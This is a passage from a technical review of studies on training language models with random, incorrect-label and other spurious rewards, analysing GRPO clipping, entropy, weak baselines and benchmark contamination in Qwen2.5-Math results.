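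### Why wrong labels are not random

Training with incorrect labels raised MATH-500 accuracy by 24.1 points after 300 steps, compared with 21.4 for random rewards. The gap was wider at step 150, and incorrect labels also improved the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, which random rewards did not. Incorrect labels can help because they reward a response only if it ends in one particular wrong answer, and one that the model itself finds likely. *Reasoning or Memorization* separately treats the inverted reward, which gives 1 to every wrong response and 0 to every right one. That reward would turn each advantage into its exact negative and push the model away from correct answers.

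Take an invented group of 16 responses to one question. Two are right, five end in the same wrong answer, three end in other wrong answers, and six go round in circles without reaching an answer. GRPO gives them these advantages:

| Responses | Number | True answers | Incorrect label | Format | Inverted | Random, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | +2.65 | −0.67 | +0.77 | −2.65 | 0 |
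| Common wrong answer | 5 | −0.38 | +1.48 | +0.77 | +0.38 | 0 |
| Other wrong answers | 3 | −0.38 | −0.67 | +0.77 | +0.38 | 0 |
| No answer | 6 | −0.38 | −0.67 | −1.29 | +0.38 | 0 |
| Average of the ten that finish | | +0.23 | +0.40 | +0.77 | −0.23 | 0 |

The incorrect label penalizes the two right responses, which is bad for this question. But like true answers and the format reward, it favours finished responses over unfinished ones, and the habit of finishing carries over to every other question. The random reward favours no kind of response on average. Lambert notes in Interconnects that it is the only one of these rewards whose advantages don't depend on what the model writes.

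Shao and colleagues offer two reasons why training with incorrect labels succeeds. First, an incorrect label can act as a format reward, since a response can match it only by containing an answer that the checker can read. Second, they suggest that many incorrect labels are close to the right answer, so they reward mostly sound reasoning. On their slides, they add that a few of the labels counted as wrong are variants of the right answer that the answer extractor failed to recognize. They did not test any of these explanations separately.

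A switch to code cannot explain any change in accuracy on the questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked through in code both before training and at step 150. Accuracy on those questions rose by 9.3 points with incorrect labels, close to the 8.5 points with true answers and the 9.9 with majority votes, and by 6.7 with the format reward. With random rewards it fell by 3.3 points, which is within sampling error of no change. All the rewards that depend on the response made the model's reasoning in code more reliable, while random rewards only made it use code more often.

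## Whether the training algorithm explains gains from random rewards

Coin-flip rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contain code from 65% to as much as 95.6%. The rewards alone cannot explain this increase, because they are unrelated to the content of the answers and the expected GRPO update right after sampling is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute it to the training algorithm's clipping rule. Oertell and colleagues also attribute the effects of random rewards to the algorithm, but they found that it could make the model worse as well as better. Chen and colleagues found gains without any clipping and argue that these gains depend on how often the starting model is right.

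### The clipping argument

Shao and colleagues updated the model eight times on each round of samples, so the ratio $\rho$ of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling can move away from 1. With a clip of 0.2, positive advantages stop raising a token's probability once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, and negative advantages stop lowering it once $\rho$ falls below 0.8.

The limits are proportional to a token's starting probability, so they leave more room for likely tokens. A token that starts at 0.5 can gain 0.10 before positive advantages stop increasing it, while a token that starts at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Above about 0.83 the upper limit never applies, because 1.2 times the starting probability is more than 1. Shao and colleagues conclude that random rewards concentrate probability on whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes code, and its code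 is usually right. In other models the same process strengthens habits that don't help.

As Mao and colleagues point out, however, clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability past its limit but does not strictly bound the size of an update. The probability can still pass the limit because updates for other tokens change the same weights, and clipping has an effect only after that happens.

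With coin-flip rewards, positive and negative advantages have the same average size and are equally likely, so they cancel as long as $\rho$ stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Outside that range one of the two no longer counts. Shao and colleagues derive the average push on a token from this:

$$\text{average push} = \mu \times \begin{cases} +\nabla_\theta\, \rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\nabla_\theta\, \rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

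Here $\nabla_\theta\,\rho$ is the change in weights that makes the token more probable, and $\mu$ is the chance that the advantage is positive times its average size when positive, about 0.48 for fair-coin rewards and 16 responses. The update lowers a token's probability if it has risen a lot since sampling and raises it if it has fallen a lot.

The formula therefore describes a force that pulls the model back toward the probabilities it had when it sampled, not a preference for likely tokens. The comparison of absolute gains doesn't explain such a preference either, because the same difference applies to losses. A token at 0.5 can lose 0.10 before reaching the lower limit, while a token at 0.01 can lose only 0.002. Clipping can favour likely tokens only if the two limits don't balance.

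One result from Qwen2.5-Math-7B also fits the formula poorly. With a coin that comes up heads once in a thousand flips, $\mu$ is about 0.004, more than a hundred times smaller than with a fair coin, yet accuracy rose by roughly the same amount. AdamW, the usual optimizer in this kind of training, rescales small gradients, which may offset much of the difference in $\mu$. The mismatch is a reason to doubt that clipping is the whole explanation, though it doesn't refute the clipping argument.

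### Whether the two limits cancel

Suppose that the model chooses between two tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 when it samples. Later updates on the same batch move the likely token's probability up or down at random:

| Likely token after some updates | Its ratio | Ratio of the unlikely token | Limit in effect | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.33 | Upper, on the unlikely token | Towards the likely token |
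| 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | None | None |
| 0.80 | 1.14 | 0.67 | Lower, on the unlikely token | Towards the unlikely token |

The zone without any push runs from a probability of 0.64 to 0.76, so its limits are equally far from 0.70. But training changes the model's scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Starting from 0.70, the difference between the two tokens' scores has to shrink by 0.27 to reach 0.64, but grow by 0.31 to reach 0.76. Random score changes of equal size therefore reach the lower limit a little sooner, and the push towards the likely token comes into play a little more often. In this example, the effects of the two limits nearly cancel, leaving a small net push towards the likely token.

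Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the two limits separately. They prove, for a simplified version of the update, that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it when a single token holds nearly all the probability. Language models mostly meet this condition. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave one token a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of the positions in its responses to grade-school mathematics problems, and after 360 training steps it did so at 92%. Entropy stayed roughly constant when random rewards were applied to a model with freshly initialized weights, which spreads its probability almost evenly.

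They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on random rewards with different limits, using three seeds per setting. Tightening the upper limit lowered entropy, and tightening the lower limit raised it. When both were at the usual setting of 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell.

One experiment measured how the upper and lower limits each affect entropy within a single update. It copied Qwen2.5-3B after its first update and ran the second update from that same state with each limit switched on or off. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0016 and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0005, so the lower limit cancelled roughly a third of the upper limit's effect. The experiment used rewards from true answers, but each effect had the same direction in the runs with random rewards.

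The evidence therefore supports the clipping argument's claim about confidence. Park and colleagues also found that random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, whereas Shao and colleagues found clear accuracy gains from random rewards only in the Qwen2.5-Math models. Clipping can explain why a model becomes more confident in the answers it already tends to give, but whether it also becomes more accurate must depend on something else.

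### Training with the clip switched off

Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping causes the gains by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B without it in three ways. They deleted clipping from the code, used all the sampled responses in a single update, or sampled only enough responses to fill one update. The last two methods work because, with one update per round, every ratio equals 1 and clipping cannot take effect. Over 650 steps, the model trained with clipping gained about 21 points on MATH-500, wrote more code, and had a higher average token probability. The models trained without clipping showed no such changes.

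The two methods that change the batch sizes also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so their flat curves may be due to less training. Deleting the clip from the code avoids this problem. When the researchers repeated those runs with other seeds, the results were erratic, and some runs reached high accuracy without clipping. Clipping is therefore not necessary for a gain, though it might make gains more dependable.

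Oertell and colleagues compared whole algorithms instead. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems with four algorithms, using random rewards and true rewards with each. PPO and GRPO clip the ratios, while RLOO and REBEL do not. RLOO compares responses much as GRPO does but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. REBEL takes pairs of responses and fits the change in their relative log probability to the difference between their rewards.

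With RLOO and REBEL, accuracy stayed flat under random rewards and rose under true rewards, as theory predicts. With PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed accuracy considerably, raising or lowering it depending on the seed.

GRPO differs from RLOO in more than clipping, so this comparison alone doesn't identify the cause. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) separates the effect of this division from that of clipping, and shows that without the division, GRPO's gradient estimate is proportional to an unbiased one. When rewards are coin flips, the division cannot favour any response on average, because every response still has an expected advantage of zero. With a fair coin, it roughly doubles the size of each advantage. Clipping is therefore the only known source of a consistent direction under random rewards.

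In a second experiment, Oertell and colleagues used a two-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of two options and receives a reward. Both options had the same average reward. The ordinary policy gradient (REINFORCE) showed no preference, but GRPO drifted towards the option that the starting policy chose more often. We would expect the same drift from the example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The experiment involves no language model or maths questions, so the preference must come from the algorithm.

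The language-model runs differ from the bandit in that GRPO raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another. A steady preference for likely behavior should move accuracy in the same direction each time the same model trains with the same settings, so chance must have had a larger effect on accuracy in those runs than the algorithm's preference did.

Chen and colleagues measured how often clipping takes effect when Qwen2.5-Math-7B is trained with rewards decided by a fair coin flip. They used most of Shao and colleagues' settings, but different software and its default prompt. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and the average was about 0.1%. They also calculated that for these settings the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the correction can't provide a meaningful learning signal.

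Under random rewards, the larger part of the update points in a random direction each time, so its sum over $n$ updates grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. The sum of a correction that always pointed the same way would grow with $n$. Even if each correction were 17 times smaller, its sum would catch up after about $17^2 \approx 290$ updates, and a run of 300 steps with eight updates each has 2,400. The clipping correction surely doesn't point in exactly the same direction each time, but a ratio of 17 is not enough to dismiss it.

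Chen and colleagues' training runs are better evidence. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its R1 model. Without clipping, random rewards raised its accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150 its gradients exploded, making the updates so large that accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, the model improved without this failure. They conclude that clipping stabilizes training but is not the source of the gain.

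The results with clipping still differ between the two studies. Shao and colleagues report gains at all four nonzero reward probabilities they tested, while Chen and colleagues saw some declines. The studies used different prompts, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is so sensitive to prompts that this could change both its starting accuracy and the response patterns that training strengthens. Neither study settles whether clipping makes gains more likely, but together they show that gains can occur without it.

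### Lower entropy and higher accuracy

Chen and colleagues agree that clipping makes the model more confident. Their dispute is over whether confidence causes the improvement. They begin with random rewards and no clipping, and prove that the expected change in entropy after one small update of size $\eta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi_{\text{new}}) - H(\pi_{\text{old}})\big] \approx -\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,\Phi(\pi_{\text{old}})\,\eta^2$$

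where $G$ is the number of responses per question and $\Phi$ depends on how lopsided the model's probabilities already are. For a choice between two options, one with probability $\beta$,

$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

At 60/40, $\Phi$ is 0.92, so entropy falls on average. At 90/10 it is −0.76, so entropy rises. The sign changes at about 82/18.

This pattern follows from the shape of the entropy curve. Plotted against the difference between the two options' scores, entropy forms a bell that peaks where the options are equally likely. Near the peak, equal steps in opposite directions lower entropy on average. Far from the peak, the curve flattens, so a step towards the middle raises entropy by more than an equal step outwards lowers it. Random updates therefore make an undecided model more decided and a very decided model slightly less so.

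Because language models are nearly certain of most tokens, the theory suggests that entropy could rise under random rewards without clipping. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy did rise without clipping, and it fell steadily with clipping. Accuracy could improve in both cases, so the gain does not require lower entropy. The proof assumes that the probabilities after each piece of text can be adjusted separately, which is not true in a real network, but the experimental results are consistent with the theory.

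Park and colleagues saw a similar separation when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with true answers. Removing the upper limit raised entropy and increased the share of questions the model solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%, averaged over four benchmarks. Its average accuracy per attempt barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. These are averages over three runs, and scores on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 varied by several points from run to run.

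Lower entropy is also not enough to improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues replaced the training questions with past AIME problems, which are much harder for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Over 20 passes through them with random rewards and clipping, its accuracy fluctuated but improved little. In one of their examples, training left a model with low entropy and poor accuracy. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, improved steadily early in the same training.

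They argue that greater confidence helps when a model's favoured responses to the training questions are mostly right, and harms when they are mostly wrong. The same condition applies to majority votes and confidence rewards. Shao and colleagues' explanation about code is similar, since the habit that clipping strengthens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B happens to be a good one. However, they examine a particular way of working, while the confidence explanation is based on how often the model is right.

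### The reward-misalignment model

Chen and colleagues try to turn the second idea into a theory. They noticed that stronger models gain more from random rewards, and that accuracy fluctuates less in models that start near 70% than in those that start around 50%. They use the theory to calculate how much is lost by using a random reward instead of a correct one.

Take $G$ responses to one question, of which $n_c$ are right and $n_i$ are wrong. Give each response its reward minus the group's average. With an answer key, these centred rewards add up to $n_c(1 - n_c/G)$ over the right responses, which is the total push in their favour. A fair coin instead rewards $f$ of the wrong responses and leaves $g$ of the right ones unrewarded. The "damage" $\Delta$ is the push that the answer key would have given minus the push that the coin gives. It simplifies to

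$$\Delta = \frac{n_c f + n_i g}{G}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

For groups of 16 responses the formulas give:

| Right responses | Push on right responses, answer key | Average push, coin flips | Expected damage | Standard deviation of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.87 |
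| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The theory fits the observation about fluctuations, because random rewards are noisiest for a model that gets half its answers right, and the noise shrinks as the model improves from there. But the noise is symmetric around one half, so the theory also predicts that a model with one right answer in 16 should train as smoothly as a model with 15. Chen and colleagues state that expected damage decreases as the number of right responses grows, which is true only when more than half the responses are right.

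The table also shows why the theory can't explain a gain. Coin-flip rewards give right responses no net push on average, whatever the model's accuracy, so the expected damage always equals the whole push that an answer key would have given. A strong model loses less relative to training with true answers, but only because that training would have helped it less. This smaller loss does not raise its accuracy above where it started.

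Chen and colleagues also prove that in a strong model, a larger share of the damage comes from groups in which the coin fails to reward more right responses than it rewards wrong ones. They take this as a sign that strong models suffer less from rewards for wrong answers. But under the simplified formula, the two kinds of mistake do equal damage on average, whatever the split between right and wrong responses. With 12 right responses and four wrong ones, for example, the coin on average rewards two wrong responses, which add 0.75 each to the damage, and fails to reward six right ones, which add 0.25 each. Both kinds of mistake therefore add 1.5 in total. Strong models produce more groups in which unrewarded right responses outnumber rewarded wrong ones mainly because they give more right responses.

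Some experiments support a link between a model's strength and its gains. With clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. In Shao and colleagues' runs, the ordinary Llama base models mostly stayed flat or got worse. But the distilled model differs from them in more than accuracy, since it had already learned from R1's examples to write long chains of reasoning. Starting accuracy also cannot fully explain the gains, because Mao and colleagues' two checkpoints improved by different amounts on identical rollouts with the same random rewards.

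Another property of GRPO may better explain the smooth curves. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if all 16 responses were identical, their contributions to the update would cancel and the weights would not move. A model whose responses are nearly identical should therefore take smaller random steps. In Shao and colleagues' runs, accuracy wandered for a while, rose, and then stayed high. A random walk that slows down where responses are alike could produce this pattern if the model's most uniform responses are also its better ones. One could test this conjecture by comparing the size of each update with the similarity of the responses behind it.

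### How many runs support each claim

Both sides agree that a coin flip carries no information about correctness, that clipping makes a model more confident, and that the result depends on whether the starting model favors good behavior. Both have also seen runs without clipping improve a great deal. They disagree about whether clipping makes improvement more likely. Answering that requires estimating the share of runs that improve with and without clipping, and few of the studies have enough runs to do so.

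| Claim | Source | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards with clipping raise accuracy | Shao and colleagues | Four coins with different chances of heads, all with gains |
| GRPO moves accuracy up or down | Oertell and colleagues | Two seeds with opposite results among those they ran |
| The upper limit lowers entropy more than the lower limit raises it | Park and colleagues | Three seeds per setting |
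| Stronger models gain more | Chen and colleagues | Average of six runs per model |
| Some random-reward runs gain far more than others | Mao and colleagues | Eight seeds per checkpoint in the main comparison |

Mao and colleagues trained one OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards eight times, starting from 13.5% on simple arithmetic problems. Four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the average gain across all eight was 26.8 points. The checkpoint came from mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining that uses a curated, more task-focused mix of data. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. These experiments used a different model and easier problems than the disputed ones, but they show that an average gain can hide large differences between runs.

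If each run had an even chance of improving, two runs would agree half the time and three would all agree a quarter of the time. Four runs would all improve about 6% of the time, so the four successful runs with coin-flip rewards are some evidence that clipped training tends to help Qwen2.5-Math-7B under Shao and colleagues' settings. Six runs would all agree about 3% of the time, so Chen and colleagues' comparison is harder to attribute to chance, provided the individual runs behind each average agree.

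A direct test of clipping would need many more runs. If clipping raised the share of runs that improve from 50% to 75%, detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level would take nearly 60 runs with clipping and as many without. Shao and colleagues' runs each took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, so the test would take roughly 23,000 GPU-hours for one model and one prompt.

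## Weak baselines and leaked test questions

A training method's gain is measured from the model's starting score, so understating that score exaggerates the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers, including those by Shao, Shafayat, Agarwal, Prabhudesai, Zhao and their colleagues. They compared the starting scores in these papers with those that Alibaba and independent testers had published for the same models. They concluded that most of the papers had understated the starting scores, and that in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the untrained model does when tested properly. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a digest of the critique, lists the alleged faults, most of which concern very low sampling temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token), unsuitable answer formats, and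 prompts without worked examples.

### Starting scores on MATH-500

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested more than thirty open models in one fixed setup, and the critics used their results for comparison. The setup uses a simple prompt without worked examples and repeats each test three times on MATH-500 and ten times on AMC and AIME. They also found that scores depend on settings that papers often don't report. Changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and running the same test on a different computing cluster moved one model's AIME 2024 score by up to 8.

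The table compares reported MATH-500 scores, in percent, with the standardized starting scores. The studies by Gao and colleagues and by Zuo and colleagues were not among the seven, but the same comparison applies to them.

| Training | Model | Reported start → end | Reported gain | Standardized start | Gain from that start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, random rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 → 70.8 | 21.4 | 64.3 | 6.5 |
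| Gao and colleagues, entropy on one question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.0 → 78.8 | 25.8 | 64.3 | 14.5 |
| Zuo and colleagues, majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7 → 83.4 | 36.7 | 64.3 | 19.1 |
| Zuo and colleagues, majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7 → 73.0 | 40.3 | 51.7 | 21.3 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues, average entropy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.2 → 82.3 | 6.1 | 77.1 | 5.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues, self-certainty | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 → 53.0 | 44.0 | 3.3 | 49.7 |

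Less than a third of the gain from random rewards remains when measured from the standardized baseline, compared with about half for majority voting and one-question entropy training. The result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly changes, because developers had already trained that model to answer in the expected way.

Zhao and colleagues did not understate Qwen2.5-1.5B's starting score, since the model scored even lower on the standardized test. But Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 57.5% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, so self-certainty training still produced a lower score than ordinary instruction tuning.

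Agarwal and colleagues reported that their token-entropy reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five benchmarks from 24.9% to 42.9%. Without that training, the model's standardized scores on the same five benchmarks average 37.5%. From that baseline, the gain is about 5 points instead of 18, although the two groups used slightly different sets of AMC problems.

### Whether a better test would raise every score

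In the public discussion of the critique, one reader pointed out that these recalculated gains subtract a starting score in one setup from a final score in another. If the better setup would also have added 15 points to the trained models' scores, the original gains would stand. The reader also noted that Alibaba's own report gives the base model only 55.4% on MATH, with four worked examples in the prompt.

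The critics replied that Alibaba's figure covers the full MATH test set, while two other groups had also measured about 64% on MATH-500. They agreed that retesting every model in one setup would be better, but they knew of no published checkpoints to test. They said their main point was that if changing the test settings raises accuracy as much as training does, it is doubtful that the training improved reasoning. The reader came away thinking that the papers give too little evidence for confidence in their conclusions, a milder verdict than the critique had first suggested.

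Measurements in *Reasoning or Memorization* suggest that a better setup would not have raised all scores equally. The researchers tested Qwen models on MATH-500 with and without the official chat template, always taking the likeliest token:

| Model | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.6 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 83.6 |
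| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.2 | 72.8 |

Removing the template raises the base models' accuracy by more than 20 points and the instruction-tuned models' by about one point. The 50.6% score with the template is close to Shao and colleagues' starting score of 49.4%, so the template probably accounts for most of their low baseline. A model trained for 300 steps with the template should, like the instruction-tuned models, gain little from its removal. In the researchers' own training runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose roughly to the level that the untrained model reaches without the template.

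A direct test would give the trained and untrained models the same set of prompts. Shao and colleagues link to the models they trained for Spurious Rewards, so others can run this test.

### A prompt made of filler text

The same team found an even stronger baseline by accident. The typesetting system LaTeX has a command, `\lipsum`, that prints Latin-looking filler text for testing page layouts. When the team wrapped this filler around each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 than with Qwen's default prompt. The filler also beat the prompts from Hochlehnert and colleagues and from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training project. The team called the filler a spurious prompt.

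The next table compares each of these baselines with the results for the five rewards that Shao and colleagues tested. It gives the trained model's score after 300 steps minus the untrained model's score, in percentage points.

| Reward | Reported start (49.4) | Standardized test (64.3) | Filler prompt (68.8) | No template (72.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | +29.1 | +14.2 | +9.7 | +6.3 |
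| Majority vote | +27.1 | +12.2 | +7.7 | +4.3 |
| Incorrect labels | +24.1 | +9.2 | +4.7 | +1.3 |
| Random | +21.4 | +6.5 | +2.0 | −1.4 |
| Format | +13.8 | −1.1 | −5.6 | −9.0 |

The standardized baseline could account for about 70% of the gain from random rewards on MATH-500, the filler prompt for about 90%, and the test without a template for all of it. The remaining 2.0 points over the filler prompt are within sampling error. Most or all of the gain therefore comes from eliciting ability the model already had.

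The rewards rank in the same order whatever the baseline, and the true-answer reward beats even the strongest baseline by about 6 points. A weak baseline therefore exaggerates all the gains but does not explain why better rewards produce larger ones.

Spurious Rewards answers the criticism by reporting that its results hold across several prompts. The gains therefore don't depend on one unlucky choice of prompt, but this leaves open whether a model trained on random rewards would beat an untrained model with the best available prompt. The researchers noticed the filler's effect by looking at test scores, so its 19.4 points include some luck, though choosing among a handful of prompts could hardly produce so large a difference on 500 questions.

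### Questions that the model can finish from memory

A better prompt can also raise a score because of contamination, the presence of test questions or their solutions in a model's pretraining data. If the test questions were in that data, a prompt that resembles an ordinary document may help the model recall the page where they appeared.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B using true answers. On AIME 2024, the three models scored between 22.7% and 30.7%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself scored 20.7%. On AIME 2025, which is newer than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they scored between 7.8% and 10.7%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting to older benchmarks.

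*Reasoning or Memorization* tested for contamination directly by giving the model only the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each test question, without a template or an instruction. It checked whether the model completed the question word for word and whether its continuation contained the right answer. One MATH-500 question asks for how many integers $n > 1$ the number $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. Given only the first 40%, which stops before $2^{24}$ appears, Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest of the question exactly, worked through it and gave the correct answer, 7. From the same text, Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

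The table shows the results for the first 60% of each question, in percent:

| Benchmark | Questions | Llama-3.1-8B completes the question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes the question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers correctly from 60% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers correctly from the full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 3.8 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| AMC | 83 | 0 | 42.2 | 43.4 | 53.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
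| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 14.7 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

Given only part of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest for more than half of MATH-500 but for none of the questions on two benchmarks released after the model. Its accuracy followed the same pattern. On AMC, it answered 43.4% of the questions correctly whether it saw 60% or 40% of the text. On AIME 2025, it answered five of the 30 questions correctly when it saw the full text, one when it saw 80% and none when it saw 60%.

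The comparison with Llama-3.1-8B is good evidence for the completions, because reciting a question requires no skill at answering it. It is weaker evidence for the answers, because without a template Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of the full MATH-500 questions correctly, so it could hardly have done well on partial ones. The instruction-tuned Llama is a fairer comparison. It correctly answered 43.6% of the full questions and 15.0% of those cut to 60%, so a model can get some truncated questions right by guessing the rest or through slight contamination. Qwen's 53.6% on the truncated questions is far above that.

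These tests establish that Qwen's pretraining data included many of the test questions, but not that Qwen memorized the answers. The model can reproduce the missing part of a question and then solve the question in the usual way. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which it could not do by recalling the original answers. Familiar questions may be easier for the model to solve because its pretraining data also included worked solutions to problems of the same form.

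The newer Qwen3 base models show the same signs, and the larger ones recited more. Given 60% of the text, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 21.8% of the MATH-500 questions, the 8-billion model 32.0% and the 14-billion model 43.6%. Wilson and colleagues' findings about majority voting come from the 4-billion model. The tests did not include any of the strongest systems of 2026.

Chen and colleagues deny that contamination affected their experiments with random rewards, because none of their training sets appears among the sources that Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math. This does not address the evidence above, which concerns test questions, and Chen and colleagues also tested on MATH-500.

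### Newly generated arithmetic

*Reasoning or Memorization* tests whether random rewards work when nothing can have leaked, using arithmetic problems generated by a program. The program takes whole numbers from 0 to 100, along with fractions, squares and cubes built from them, and combines these at random with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The benchmark, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from one step to 20. One five-step problem combines $45^2$, $81^2$ and a small fraction to give 8586.00036544592.

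An ordinary reward of 1 or 0 would almost never pay out on such answers, so the researchers gave partial credit. For a response $a$, a reference answer $b$ and a tiny constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

In the example above, an answer of 8586 gets a reward of nearly 1. An answer of 8600 gets about 0.5 because it is wrong by more than 1 but close in relative terms, and an answer of −8586 gets 0. A model can therefore raise its average reward considerably by getting the rough size right, so a higher reward does not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

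The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems. Rewards based on the reference answers steadily raised the score above the starting model's best-of-16 mark, which is the average of the best reward among 16 attempts. Coin-flip rewards and incorrect labels left the score unchanged or brought small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, which the researchers attribute to learning the answer format. These gains faded on the ten-step problems. An inverted reward, which favors wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never passed its own best-of-16 mark, even with correct rewards.

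Passing that mark is the strongest sign of learning in the study. A typical answer after training was better than the best of 16 answers before it, so training did more than make the model give its good answers more often. The researchers think the model learned to chain single arithmetic steps that it could already do accurately.

They also conclude that contamination must be the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. They argue that if random rewards helped Qwen because it is strong at mathematics, the same rewards should have helped on clean problems, but those rewards did not.

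This step is less secure than the result itself. Long decimal arithmetic differs from competition problems in many ways besides being new. Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help a model only where its favoured responses are mostly right, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy falls as the calculations get longer. Their account therefore also predicts little gain on ten-step problems, even if no questions leaked. Telling the two explanations apart would require new problems that the model already solves as often as those in MATH-500.

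The researchers use Shao and colleagues' argument that GRPO's clipping favours tokens that are already very likely to explain how random rewards could bring out memorized answers. They found that the numbers in MATH-500 answers mostly had high probabilities before and after training, whereas the probabilities of those in ten-step arithmetic varied widely. As with the original argument, clipping can't be the whole explanation, because runs without it also produced gains.

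The conference version of *Reasoning or Memorization*, which AAAI published in March 2026, keeps the conclusion about contamination. It recommends testing on uncontaminated benchmarks and with several model families.

### Looking for recall inside the model

If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already memorized the answers, it is odd that it needed training to give them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* examines the model's internal workings before and after training with spurious rewards, and proposes that the training switches on a previously little-used route to stored answers.

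Their first measure is perplexity, which shows how surprising a model finds a text. For an answer of $T$ tokens, let $q_t$ be the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th token after reading the question and the earlier part of the answer. The perplexity of the answer is then

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(q_1\, q_2 \cdots q_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token of the answer a probability of 0.5, and about 1.1 if it gives each a probability of 0.9. The researchers tracked perplexity through 150 steps of training on incorrect labels. On MATH-500, the model became better at predicting the correct answer directly after the question, so the perplexity of the answers fell, but the perplexity of the full text, question included, rose. In Llama and OLMo models both figures rose, and on LiveMathBench the perplexity of the answers stayed high. The MATH-500 pattern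 looks more like recall than any other evidence in the study, because the model had no working between the question and the answer and had been rewarded for wrong answers.

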